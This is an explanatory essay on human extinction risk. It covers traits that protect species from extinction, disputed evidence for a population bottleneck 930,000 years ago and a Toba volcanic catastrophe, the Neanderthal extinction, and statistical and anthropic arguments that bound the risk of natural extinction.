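Snyder-Beattie and colleagues name three traits associated with a lower risk of extinction: a wide range, a large population and a broad diet. Humans have all three to an extreme degree. They also have large bodies and long generation times, which are sometimes associated with a higher risk.

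A wide range makes it more likely that births still exceed deaths somewhere, a large population can absorb more bad luck, and an animal with a broad diet can switch foods when one fails. Scheele and colleagues found that frog species living across larger areas and a greater span of altitudes had milder declines, perhaps because some of those places did not suit the fungus. The difference may be partly an illusion, since it is easier to be sure that a frog has vanished from one valley than from half a continent. Large numbers alone did not save the Christmas Island rats, which went from abundance to extinction in about twenty years on an island of 135 square kilometres.

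These traits should help less in a mass extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues define a mass extinction partly by the loss of many geographically widespread groups, so a wide range alone cannot have been enough to ensure survival. A broad diet is also little help if most foods fail at once. The traits may still improve a species' chances, because some species survived each mass extinction, but humanity's excellent score on them is mainly evidence of safety in ordinary times.

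The recent record may also exaggerate the danger to people because most known extinctions happened on islands. Islands make up about 5% of the world's land but account for 75% of known extinctions of birds, mammals, reptiles and amphibians since 1500. An island species often has a small population, no experience of outside predators and nowhere else to go. An introduced snake could not do to humanity what the treesnake did to Guam's birds. The chytrid fungus is a better comparison because it killed off species across whole continents, but it needed hundreds of host species, many of which had small ranges.

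The greatest difference is that people can work out what is killing them. The rats of Christmas Island and the frogs had no way to quarantine ships or stop the frog trade. For ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, one condition for human extinction is that our ability to learn about the threat and respond to it also falls short. People have even done this for other species. Szabo and colleagues credit conservation with preventing at least 31 bird extinctions over a century.

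However, a response takes time. Researchers began searching in earnest for what was killing the frogs only after the worst of the declines. Two decades after the fungus was discovered, when Scheele and colleagues published their study, nobody had a proven way to control it in the wild. People would surely look much harder for the cause if humans were dying, but they might still start late.

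## How close have our ancestors come to extinction, and what saw them through?

Early humans had none of the science that people would now use to identify a threat, and there were probably few of them for most of the past million years. Researchers have proposed two occasions on which our ancestors almost died out: a population crash that began about 930,000 years ago, and the eruption of the Toba volcano in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago. A real near miss would support both sides of the argument about intent, since it would show that natural causes can nearly wipe humans out and that a tiny population can recover.

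Both claims face serious objections. Other human species, including the Neanderthals, certainly died out, and their extinction is the closest precedent for our own.

### A population crash 930,000 years ago

Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, studied the genomes of 3,154 living people and estimated that their ancestral population had only about 1,280 breeding individuals between about 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest*, this implies the loss of 98.7% of our ancestors, long before our species appeared.

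The oldest human DNA that anyone has recovered is about 400,000 years old, so the team had to work backwards from living people. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Take a short stretch of DNA and trace two copies of it back through the generations. Eventually both descend from a single copy in one ancestor. Each person carries two copies, so N breeding individuals carry 2N between them, and the chance that two lineages meet in any one generation is 1 in 2N. Lineages therefore meet sooner in a small population.
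2. Find the mutations. A mutation passes to every copy that descends from the one where it arose, so a recent mutation usually turns up in only a few of the copies sampled, while a common one is usually old.
3. Count how many mutations appear in one copy, how many in two, how many in three, and so on. Geneticists call the result the site frequency spectrum. In a population that had always been the same size, mutations found in two copies would be half as common as those found in one, and those found in three would be a third as common.
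4. Work out what spectrum each possible history would produce, and choose the history that fits best. A crash distorts the spectrum because many lineages meet within a short time.

The table shows how strong this effect would be over 117,000 years, or about 4,900 generations at the generation length of 24 years that Hu and colleagues assumed. Their figures imply that the population before the crash was close to the largest of the three sizes.

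| Breeding individuals | Chance that two lineages meet in one generation | Pairs of lineages that meet within 117,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 1 in 2,560 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 22% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 2.4% |

The figure of 1,280 is an effective population size, so the real number of people may have been much higher. Aaron Ragsdale, a population geneticist not involved in the study, also told Smithsonian Magazine that brief drops in numbers could make the population look small over a much longer period. Effective size over many generations is roughly a harmonic mean, which gives small values more weight. If a population had 10,000 breeding individuals for nine generations and 100 for one, its effective size over all ten would be only about 920. Ragsdale thought it "a bit of a stretch" to conclude that our ancestors were on the verge of extinction, although a population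 that kept falling to 100 would still have been in danger.

### The dispute over the method

The crash may not have happened at all. Popular Archaeology reports that Hu and colleagues found it directly in all ten African populations they studied, but detected only a weak signal in the 40 non-African ones. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, consider this pattern suspicious. The ancestors of non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, and even the most distantly related African groups separated less than 400,000 years ago. All of these populations shared the same ancestors 900,000 years ago, so a crash then should show up in all of them.

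The migration out of Africa could have obscured the crash in the genomes of non-Africans. Only a small group of people left to found the populations of other continents, and many of their descendants' genetic lineages converge on shared ancestors in that group, leaving fewer to trace back to 930,000 years ago. Hu, Hao and colleagues (2021) reported in an earlier version of their study, *Genomic inference of a human super bottleneck in Mid-Pleistocene transition*, that further modelling confirmed the crash in non-Africans.

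Deng, Nielsen and Song's second objection is harder to answer. Very different population histories can produce almost the same site frequency spectrum. They calculated the spectrum for the history that Hu and colleagues had proposed, then used a program called mushi to look for a history without sudden changes that would produce nearly the same spectrum. They found one with only a mild decline.

Next they simulated DNA from a population with this gentler history and tested three programs on it. Relate and MSMC2 roughly recovered the simulated history, but FitCoal, the program Hu's team had written, inferred a sharp, severe bottleneck that was not in it. Random noise could not explain the mistake, because Deng and colleagues had given FitCoal the exact spectrum that the gentler history should produce. They also point out that the original study gave no measure of statistical uncertainty. Cousins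 and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, compared the two kinds of history with real data and found that the one with the bottleneck fitted worse.

Members of the original team replied in July 2026 with *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They ran ten billion simulations to find the spectrum that a given population history produces, and compared the results with the predictions of FitCoal and mushi. The team's home institution, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reports in *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026) that FitCoal matched the simulations in 194 of 215 categories and was very close in the rest, while mushi's estimates were off by a factor of about 100. When the team simulated a population that had gone through the crash, FitCoal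 detected the crash and mushi did not. The team also reports no significant difference between the bottlenecks it infers in African and non-African populations.

These results show that FitCoal can detect a real crash, but they don't answer Deng and colleagues' complaint that it also detects crashes that never happened. Deng and colleagues had also deliberately set mushi to avoid sudden changes, so its failure to find one would be unsurprising under similar settings. The errors in mushi's spectrum could matter more. If they were large enough, the gentler history might not look like a crash after all, and the criticism would be much weaker. The most useful test would be to run FitCoal on a wide range of simulated populations that never crashed and count how often it reports a crash.

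All these histories might also be too simple, because they treat our ancestors as one population that mated at random. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, found a better fit for two populations that separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 300,000 years ago. Lineages cannot meet in a common ancestor while they are in separate populations, so a split can look like a change in size. The population that supplied about 80% of our ancestry went through a strong bottleneck right after the split, more than half a million years before the crash that Hu and colleagues reported, and the team could not find an equally good model without a bottleneck. The other population had an effective size of about 39,000. If that is right, our ancestors as a whole were not close to extinction even when one branch of them was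 small. But the team had to assume that the second population stayed the same size throughout, so they would have missed a crash there.

The fossil evidence is just as hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues think that a gap in the African fossil record supports the crash. In an interview for Ashworth's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, Chris Stringer of London's Natural History Museum points to several sites where people seem to have been living at the time. The dates for some of these sites span hundreds of thousands of years, so they may not settle the matter. Other humans were alive in this period, including *Homo erectus* and, in Spain, *Homo antecessor*, so there would probably still have been humans even if the crash was real and our ancestors had died out.

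### The eruption of Toba

The Toba eruption threw out between 2,800 and 5,300 cubic kilometres of rock in about two weeks, roughly a thousand times as much as Mount Pinatubo did in 1991. In the 1990s, the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose suggested that the resulting volcanic winter might explain a bottleneck in human populations around the time of the eruption (University of Cape Town, 2018). Cosmos' *Evidence suggests Toba volcanic winter was less lethal than thought* puts the proposed low point at a few thousand people worldwide.

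A small group of migrants leaving Africa would explain the genetic evidence for this hypothesis more simply. The anthropologist John Hawks, reviewing research on our deep ancestry in 2026, notes that the small effective population size between about 70,000 and 40,000 years ago appears in people whose ancestors left Africa. No population in sub-Saharan Africa shows such a pronounced dip, though a worldwide crash should have affected Africans too.

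Climate evidence now also suggests that Toba did not cause a disaster in Africa. Estimates of the sulphur it put into the upper atmosphere range from 100 million to 9 billion tonnes, so models of the cooling produced very different results. Sediment cores from Lake Malawi suggested that the eruption had little effect on the region's climate, as National Geographic (2018) reports, but they were not detailed enough to show changes from one year to the next.

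Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, found a better record in Lake Chala, near Mount Kilimanjaro. The lake bed gains a dark layer of mud in the warmer, wetter months and a pale layer of algae in the cool dry season, when cooling and wind stir up nutrients from below. Toba's ash forms a line 0.3 millimetres thick, so the team could count the seasons on either side of it. The pale layer from the first dry season after the eruption was unusually thick compared with those of the previous 260 years, and the next rains were weak. The acute drought probably lasted no more than about 18 months. The team's best estimate of the maximum cooling is about 0.5°C. Equally thick layers formed in later decades without a volcanic cause.

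People in South Africa lived through the Toba eruption without obvious trouble. Smith, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Thrived in South Africa through the Toba Eruption*, identified microscopic glass from Toba at two sites on the south coast, Pinnacle Point and Vleesbaai. Evidence cited in the University of Wollongong's *Ancient humans flourished through supervolcano eruption* suggests that people occupied the sites continuously from 90,000 to 50,000 years ago. Smith and colleagues suggest that people may have survived through a combination of the region's uniquely rich resources and fully modern behaviour, though we cannot tell from the find alone how much each contributed.

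The best evidence of what people did during the Toba supereruption comes from Shinfa-Metema 1, a site beside a tributary of the Blue Nile in north-western Ethiopia. Kappelman, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive foraging behaviours in the Horn of Africa during Toba supereruption*, found volcanic glass from Toba there among the remains of meals and tools. The inhabitants hunted animals ranging from antelopes to monkeys and apparently cooked them over fires. Small triangular stone points from the site are probably arrowheads, which would make them the oldest evidence of archery.

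Long dry seasons were normal at the site. When the river stopped flowing, people hunted the animals that came to the remaining waterholes. As the waterholes shrank, fish became easier to trap, and people could catch them without special equipment. According to UT Austin's *Surviving a Volcanic Supereruption May Have Facilitated Human Dispersal Out of Africa*, the eruption seems to have made the dry season longer, and people responded by eating more fish. Kappelman thinks that people who had used up the food around one waterhole would have moved on to the next, and that such moves along seasonal rivers may eventually have led people out of Africa.

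This is a good example of adaptability, but less impressive as an escape from extinction. Arizona State University's *Research shows humans thrived through Toba super-volcanic eruption* (2018) describes a scenario in which year after year passes without a summer, trees die and antelopes starve. If East Africa instead had a drought of less than two years and half a degree of cooling, its inhabitants faced much milder conditions. The people at Shinfa-Metema 1 also already knew how to live through a dry season, so they did not have to invent a new way of life to survive a longer one.

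The evidence can't rule out heavy losses elsewhere. Park and colleagues make an exception for places that received thick ash, such as parts of India. They also date the eruption to the northern winter, which would have sent more of its haze into the northern hemisphere. Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, found that people lived in northern India both before and after the eruption. But stone tools seldom show whether the same families stayed. If nine in ten people at a site had died and newcomers had arrived a few decades later, archaeologists might see no break in occupation.

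South-eastern Arabia does have a gap in its archaeological record, from about 80,000 to 60,000 years ago, with different stone tools before and after. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* suggests that the Toba eruption may have caused a local extinction there. But the gap begins several thousand years before the eruption, so a hostile desert climate may be enough to explain it.

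It is also uncertain how long Toba was active. *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba’s last volcanic activity* uses ash layers in the seabed to argue that the great eruption was probably one of six over about 10,000 years. A single catastrophic winter would be less likely if the ash and sulphur were spread over a longer period.

The Campanian Ignimbrite eruption, a much smaller one that struck southern Italy about 40,000 years ago, shows how local the effects can be. *The Campanian Ignimbrite Eruption* describes a marked gap in occupation at nearby sites, while some sites in the Balkans show no clear interruption.

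### The humans who did not survive

Neanderthals lived from Spain to southern Siberia and disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Researchers have offered four main explanations, none of which requires anyone to have intended the extinction: the climate, small and scattered populations, competition with *Homo sapiens*, and interbreeding.

*Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on the first two. The team recovered mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, from ten Neanderthals and compared it with 49 previously published sequences. Earlier Neanderthals belonged to several maternal lineages, but 20 of the 22 late ones belonged to a single lineage that began to diversify about 65,000 years ago, during a cold period. Archaeological sites from this time cluster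 in southern France. The team concludes that Neanderthals had probably retreated to a refuge there, and that their descendants later spread across Europe again and replaced most of the older lineages.

After this recovery, the effective size of the maternal population began to fall steeply about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point about 42,000 years ago. A climate-based model of where Neanderthals could live also shows their potential range at its smallest around the time they vanished.

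Climate is therefore a plausible cause, but Neanderthals had already survived one severe contraction. The obvious difference the second time was that *Homo sapiens* were present, and they were spreading through Europe by about 45,000 years ago. Fotiadou and colleagues did not test whether competition played a part. Their estimate of the decline also comes from mitochondrial DNA alone, which follows a single line of inheritance and can misrepresent the whole population.

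Either cause would have been more dangerous to small populations. Hawks notes that Neanderthals and Denisovans, a related group known mostly from DNA, were highly inbred over a long period. This suggests they lived in small populations that had little contact with each other. Such populations would have been vulnerable to bad luck and harmful genes.

Competition could have driven the Neanderthals to extinction without violence. Suppose that there were 10,000 Neanderthals, and that *Homo sapiens* took so much of the game and so many of the best shelters that only 95 Neanderthal children reached adulthood for every 100 adults in the previous generation. The population would shrink by 5% a generation, slowly enough that people on both sides might not have noticed. After 180 generations, or about 4,500 years, only one Neanderthal would be left. That is roughly the time between the start of the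 Neanderthals' decline and their disappearance. The starting population is invented, but a larger one would not have lasted much longer.

Interbreeding certainly happened, since many living populations have about 2% Neanderthal ancestry and Papua New Guineans also have about 3% Denisovan ancestry. If one Neanderthal in twenty had joined a *Homo sapiens* group and raised children there, the Neanderthal population would have lost the same 5% a generation. Mixing did not always lead to extinction, however. Hawks describes evidence that Neanderthals got an estimated 6–10% of their ancestry from an earlier wave of interbreeding with African relatives, long before they disappeared.

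Some Neanderthals therefore have billions of living descendants. The population would not really have died out if all of it had merged into ours, but 2% is a small genetic inheritance, and most Neanderthals may have left no descendants.

I think our species probably contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction, mainly because their decline coincided with our arrival and because many large mammals disappeared after people reached other places. The timing alone cannot prove this, since the climate was also changing. If *Homo sapiens* was responsible, the extinction was almost certainly unintended and would have been a side effect of people trying to feed themselves. Some groups may have fought and killed each other, but a band of hunters in France could not have known how many Neanderthals lived in Croatia, let alone planned to kill them all.

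Even less evidence exists for other extinct humans. *Homo naledi*, a small-brained species from South Africa, left fossils between 335,000 and 241,000 years old. The earliest *Homo sapiens* fossils are from about the same period, so the two may have met. But *Homo naledi* is known from only one cave system, so it could have survived long after its last known fossil, and nobody can connect its disappearance to a particular cause.

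### Adaptability, numbers and luck

The usual explanation for our own survival is that *Homo sapiens* was unusually adaptable, and there is good evidence that it could live in very different places. People in Ethiopia fished and hunted beside a seasonal river, while people in South Africa lived on a rich coast. *Earliest Stone-Tipped Projectiles from the Ethiopian Rift Date to >279,000 Years Ago* notes that people had settled on the Red Sea coast by 125,000 years ago. *78,000-year-old record of Middle and Later Stone Age innovation* (Shipton, Roberts and colleagues, 2018) describes a long record of new techniques in an East African tropical forest.

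A varied diet was one safeguard, and contact with other groups may have been another. Early *Homo sapiens* at Herto in Ethiopia used obsidian, a volcanic glass, from up to 289 kilometres away. They may have fetched it themselves, but if they got it through exchange or gifts, they knew people far away who might take them in during a bad year. Culture also helps, because children can learn to make a bow without inventing it. A population with many such skills has more ways to respond to a new problem than any one person could devise in a lifetime.

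Adaptability can explain why our ancestors survived and other humans died out only if those other humans had less of it. But Neanderthals could adapt. They lived in a wide range of climates for hundreds of thousands of years. Fotiadou and colleagues link their recovery from the cold period to research suggesting that they developed new tools and new patterns of movement. Late Neanderthals also made many kinds of tools, even though they were genetically so alike. *Homo erectus* appeared about two million years ago and survived for over a million years, several times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

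Some populations of our own species failed too, so belonging to an adaptable species was evidently not enough to save a local population. Kappelman and colleagues note that *Homo sapiens* left Africa several times more than 100,000 years ago, but that the main ancestors of today's non-Africans left later. The earlier migrants either died out or left few descendants. People had lived in south-eastern Arabia since between 210,000 and 170,000 years ago, and they may have vanished from there as well. *Human population dynamics in Upper Paleolithic Europe inferred from fossil dental phenotypes* finds signs that later groups of *Homo sapiens* replaced earlier ones in western Europe during the last ice age.

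The later migrants may have been more adaptable because they had had longer to accumulate knowledge, and probable arrowheads from 74,000 years ago are consistent with this. But the explanation is difficult to test because the main evidence that the later migrants were more adaptable is that they survived.

Population size may have mattered more. The ancestors of living people had much greater genetic variety than Neanderthals or Denisovans, which normally indicates a larger population. Hawks thinks it more likely that our ancestors had lived in long-separated groups that later came together. Living separately would also have helped them survive, because groups in different parts of Africa were unlikely to suffer the same drought or epidemic at the same time, and if one died out, the others could later settle its territory.

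Yet a large population cannot have been essential at every stage. The people who left Africa and settled the rest of the world had a low effective size between about 70,000 and 40,000 years ago, which includes the period when Neanderthals were disappearing. The first Americans also came from a small number of founders, and their descendants spread across two continents. Both groups grew after entering new territory, which would have been hard without the ability to learn about unfamiliar animals, plants and climates. They also had a large advantage over an isolated population in decline, because the people they left behind could have tried again if they had failed.

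Luck is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because only one human species is left. Suppose that five human species each had a 20% chance of surviving to the present, regardless of their abilities. The most likely result would be exactly one survivor, with a probability of 41%. Its members would differ from the other species in many ways, and any of these differences could look like the reason they survived. Chance less easily explains why our species also spread to almost every habitat on land, often soon after reaching a new continent. Adaptability explains that expansion much better than it explains why we avoided extinction.

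The expansion in turn reduced the risk of extinction, but only from local disasters. Every shock in this record seems to have affected some inhabited parts of the world much less than others, so the record provides little evidence about how people would cope if food supplies failed everywhere at once.

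## What does our survival so far say about the odds?

*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, which would be unlikely if the species faced a high risk of extinction every year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used this to calculate an upper limit on the risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. Nobody intends a natural cause, so the limit covers one class of unintended extinction.

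### From years survived to a limit

Suppose that the chance of extinction is the same every year, and call it μ. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − μ, and the chance of surviving t years in a row is very nearly:

e^(−μt)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Fossils suggest that a constant extinction risk is a fair approximation for many kinds of organisms. If the risk varied, the formula still works for the average risk.

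At a yearly extinction risk of 0.000069, or roughly 1 in 14,000, μt over 200,000 years is 13.8. The chance of surviving that long would be e^(−13.8), or about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore consider it nearly certain that the true risk is lower.

The upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction is lower if we accept less certainty. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, humanity would have a 1 in 10 chance of lasting 200,000 years. A longer record also lowers the limit, and researchers can start the record at a 315,000-year-old fossil from Morocco or at the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago.

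| Record of survival | Chance of surviving that long at the limit | Limit per year | Limit per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% |

These figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. A risk of 1 in 10 million a year would have given our species a 98% chance of lasting 200,000 years, and a risk of 1 in 100 million a 99.8% chance. Our survival is almost equally likely under both, so we can use it to rule out high risks but not to distinguish between low ones.

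"One in a million" is the chance that we would have survived this long if the risk were at the limit. It is not the probability that the true risk exceeds the limit, which depends partly on what someone believed beforehand. Suppose someone was 99% sure that the risk was 1 in 14,000 and gave the other 1% to a negligible risk. After learning how old our species is, they should put the chance that the risk is 1 in 14,000 at about 1 in 10,000.

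Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives a single estimate using a formula for things that have never failed. The yearly risk is 1/(3n), where n is the number of years without a failure. For 200,000 years of human survival, the risk is about two in a million. For nuclear weapons, which had existed for 77 years at the time, the same formula gives about four in a thousand. Neither record contains an extinction, so the second figure is about 2,600 times the first only because its record is shorter.

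The limit for the genus needs more caution, because several human species died out during those two million years and only one survives. As a check, the median lifetime of a hominin species (the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives) is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the risk is constant, these medians imply a yearly chance of extinction between about 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million. Both figures are below all the limits in the table, although our own ancestors may have caused some of the extinctions. Even the highest fossil estimate for mammals is well below the limits for *Homo sapiens*.

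### Could anyone have found a shorter record?

An obvious objection to this calculation is that nobody would be here to do it if humanity had died out. *Homo sapiens* may also have needed a long time to develop science, in which case every scientist would find a long record of survival, whether the risk was high or low.

This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can examine the record. *Observer selection effects*, a teaching note from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses our ancestry as an example. Everyone alive has an unbroken chain of ancestors that goes back to microbes and survived at least five mass extinctions. Very few lines of descent lasted that long, but we can't infer that ours will stay as lucky, because anyone able to look back would find an unbroken chain.

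Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters with four models of how a species becomes an observer, meaning that it becomes able to study its own past:

- **One chance event.** It is equally likely at any time, like a mutation that makes complex language possible.
- **One event that grows more likely.** A rising population, for example, might speed up cultural change.
- **Several chance events in sequence.** These could be successive advances in tools, culture and language.
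- **A fixed wait.** Observers appear after a set number of years, never sooner or later.

The limit holds in the first three models because the event needed for observers can happen early by chance. Suppose that this event usually takes a million years, but that species like ours typically last only 1,000 years. Nearly all of them would die out before anyone could study fossils. In the few that didn't, the event would have come after about 1,000 years on average, because a species that waited longer would probably have died out first. Their scientists would find a record of about 1,000 years, so a record of 200,000 years would still be strong evidence against such a high risk.

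With one chance event, the selection effect can multiply e^(−μt) by at most 1 + μt. At the strictest limit, this raises the probability of survival from one in a million to about 15 in a million. Restoring the original level of confidence requires raising that limit from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000 a year, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 50,000.

A fixed wait is different because nobody can become an observer early. If the wait lasts τ years, only the years after it count as evidence, and the formula becomes e^(−μ(t−τ)). After a wait of 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 would count. Even at a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would have a 61% chance of surviving those 5,000 years. If the wait took the whole 200,000 years, we could learn nothing about the risk from the record.

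Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model because biological and cultural change nearly always involves some chance. They imagine a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and a fixed wait of 200,000 years, and put the chance of surviving the wait at 1 in 200 million. The formula gives about 1 in 485 million, which makes their point slightly stronger. Anyone who believes our ancestors were that lucky should also allow that, with a different stroke of luck, science could have developed within 10,000 years, which the model rules out.

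The other models behave like a fixed wait only under extreme assumptions. If observers appear only after a sequence of events, the sequence would need about 16 very slow steps to make a 200,000-year record unsurprising at the strictest limit. The chance of observers appearing in the first 100,000 years would then be below 0.02%. Archaeology suggests that the timing varies more than that. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

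People who made art could not necessarily have developed science, though, and something may have held everyone back. Baum notes that the warm, stable climate of the past 10,000 years may have been crucial for civilisation, and that our species had lived through only one earlier warm period, which began about 130,000 years ago. If observers could not have appeared before then, the first 70,000 years of the record would not count. The remaining 130,000 years would still put the strictest limit on the extinction risk at about 1 in 9,400 a year, as long as observers could have appeared soon after that warm period began. A delay weakens the limit, but would invalidate it only if the delay were nearly fixed and almost as long as the whole record.

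### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers think selection effects are a more serious problem. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people underestimate the frequency of any catastrophe that could have prevented them from existing. The "shadow" is the set of histories that left no one to observe them.

Their example is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and leaves human survivors only 10% of the time. Among 2,000 planets like ours, the eruption would strike 1,000 and leave survivors on 100 of them, while the other 1,000 would escape it. People would then live on 1,100 planets, and those on only 100 of these, or 1 in 11, would find the eruption in their past. The true chance was 1 in 2, or 5.5 times as high.

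This factor is larger for deadlier events. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates from history for an event that always kills everyone. They count asteroid impacts and giant eruptions among the affected hazards. The bias should be smaller where we have evidence from elsewhere, such as stellar explosions in other galaxies.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already made a similar argument about vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. To avoid the bias, they used the Earth's formation date, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They concluded that such an event would strike a habitable planet less than once in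 a billion years on average.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no bias to correct. Suppose Jack lives on Earth and Jill lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. Both study Earth's volcanic eruptions. Jill could have discovered that an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, and Jack could not. But they have the same geological record, and both know that people on Earth survived. If Jill can use those facts to estimate how often eruptions happen, so can Jack, because the estimate depends on the evidence he has and not on whether he could have had different evidence.

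According to Thomas, the factor of 5.5 describes what survivors should expect to find given the true chance, not what they should infer about the true chance from what they find. If the true chance is 1 in 2, survivors should expect to find eruptions in only 1 period in 11. That doesn't mean survivors who find eruptions in 1 period in 11 should believe the true chance is 1 in 2, because a chance that high would probably have killed them. Suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which their ancestors survived. The table compares two explanations, again assuming that people survive an eruption 10% of the time.

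| | True chance is 1 in 2 | True chance is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exactly this history | 0.05% | 3.9% |
| Chance of this history, given that people survived | 39% | 10% |

The first row favours the lower risk by about 72 to 1, while the second favours the higher risk by about 4 to 1. The second row assumes survival, so it leaves out the evidence that survival itself provides. For this reason, Thomas thinks the first row is the right one to use. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 essay, makes a related point with an imaginary planet where the colour of the sky stands in for survival. It concludes that the colour is irrelevant and the inhabitants should keep their simple estimate.

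Whether survival counts as evidence depends on how we came to have the record. Thomas compares two studies of people on a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians, the fact that none has died of a heart attack is little evidence about the diet. If the researcher picks ten people at random in their youth and all reach 100, that is strong evidence. Defenders of the anthropic shadow think we are like the centenarians, since only survivors can ask the question. Thomas's answer is persuasive as long as Jack and Jill know the same relevant facts, but, as Thomas acknowledges, it also depends on a disputed view about how people should reason from their own existence.

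Thomas thinks that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did not need to correct for selection, because their correction treats the eventual arrival of observers as background knowledge when it is evidence of a low risk. Thomas argues that counting this evidence restores the original limit on natural extinction, even if the wait for observers was fixed. If Thomas is wrong, the limit still holds unless the wait was both very long and nearly fixed.

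The other great apes also provide some evidence, because we would be here whether or not they had survived. Most of them show no population crash around the time of the Toba eruption, which makes it less likely that humans survived it by extraordinary luck.

### An argument from birth order

The Doomsday argument uses the number of people born so far instead of the number of years survived, and reaches a much gloomier conclusion. About 100 billion people have been born to date. If you are equally likely to be anywhere in the order of all human births, there is an even chance that you are in the second half, in which case fewer than 100 billion people are still to come. More generally, with r births so far, the chance that humanity ends before another B births is:

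B / (B + r)

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, applies this rule to a world with 140 million births a year. That is 0.14% of the 100 billion past births, and allowing for uncertainty about that total brings the risk of extinction to about 0.2% a year. Simpson estimates a 13% chance that humanity will not outlast this century and a 50% chance that it will survive about 700 more years.

The Doomsday argument's risk of 0.2% a year is 28 times the strictest limit in the first table. The two figures are compatible because the limit covers only natural causes, while the argument covers all causes. But the higher figure comes largely from the choice to count people rather than years. If we apply the same rule to humanity's 200,000 years so far, the chance of extinction in the next 100 years is 0.05%, compared with about 12% if we count births at the present rate.

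The usual objection to the inference from birth order is that you are more likely to exist if more people exist, which cancels the inference. Simpson replies that a universe can contain many people because it has many small civilisations, in which case an early place in the birth order is unsurprising. Nobody has observed another civilisation, so this reply depends on assumptions about how large they are.

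Another difficulty is deciding whom to count. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) points out that the same person can apply the argument to *Homo sapiens* and to the whole genus, and describes birth order as only slightly informative. It estimates that there have been about 50 billion births so far, which would double the yearly risk under Simpson's rule. Simpson thinks having several possible groups is harmless, because each gives a reasonable estimate of its own total.

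Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, considers the standard argument flawed but examines a descendant of it. We seem to live at a crucial point in history, yet it is unlikely in advance that we would be among the most important people who will ever live. One explanation is that there won't be many more people. Mogensen does not think we have to accept that conclusion either.

The 0.2% figure deserves little weight as a forecast because it takes no account of actual threats. It would be the same if nobody had invented nuclear weapons. It is also a limit on births rather than time, as Simpson acknowledges, so a lower birth rate would spread the same number of people over a longer future.

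### New threats, and old ones made worse

We can learn almost nothing from our survival so far about threats that are only a few decades old. If the risk of extinction had been 1% a year since 1945, humanity would still have had a 45% chance of surviving the 80 years that followed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore apply their limit only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history.

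Baum argues that this excludes much of what people call natural risk, because a natural event can do more damage now than it could to early humans. A deadly disease might once have killed a single isolated group and left no trace for archaeologists, but today travellers could carry it around the world. A solar storm would not have harmed early humans, but one in 1967 interfered with an American missile-warning system in Alaska, and US forces suspected Soviet jamming. Baum also documents seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an object from space hit the Earth and prompted some military reaction. Even a small impact could start a nuclear war if a government mistook it for a nuclear attack.

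People may also have become less able to cope. Baum imagines a future in which nobody is a subsistence farmer and a disaster leaves subsistence farming as the only way to live. Early humans' survival is weak evidence about that situation, and no evidence about whether a modern civilisation would collapse, because they did not have one. Baum considers both collapse and extinction, but does not calculate how often collapse would lead to extinction. The limit on extinction risk inferred from our past survival may therefore not apply today, but this does not show that the risk is high.

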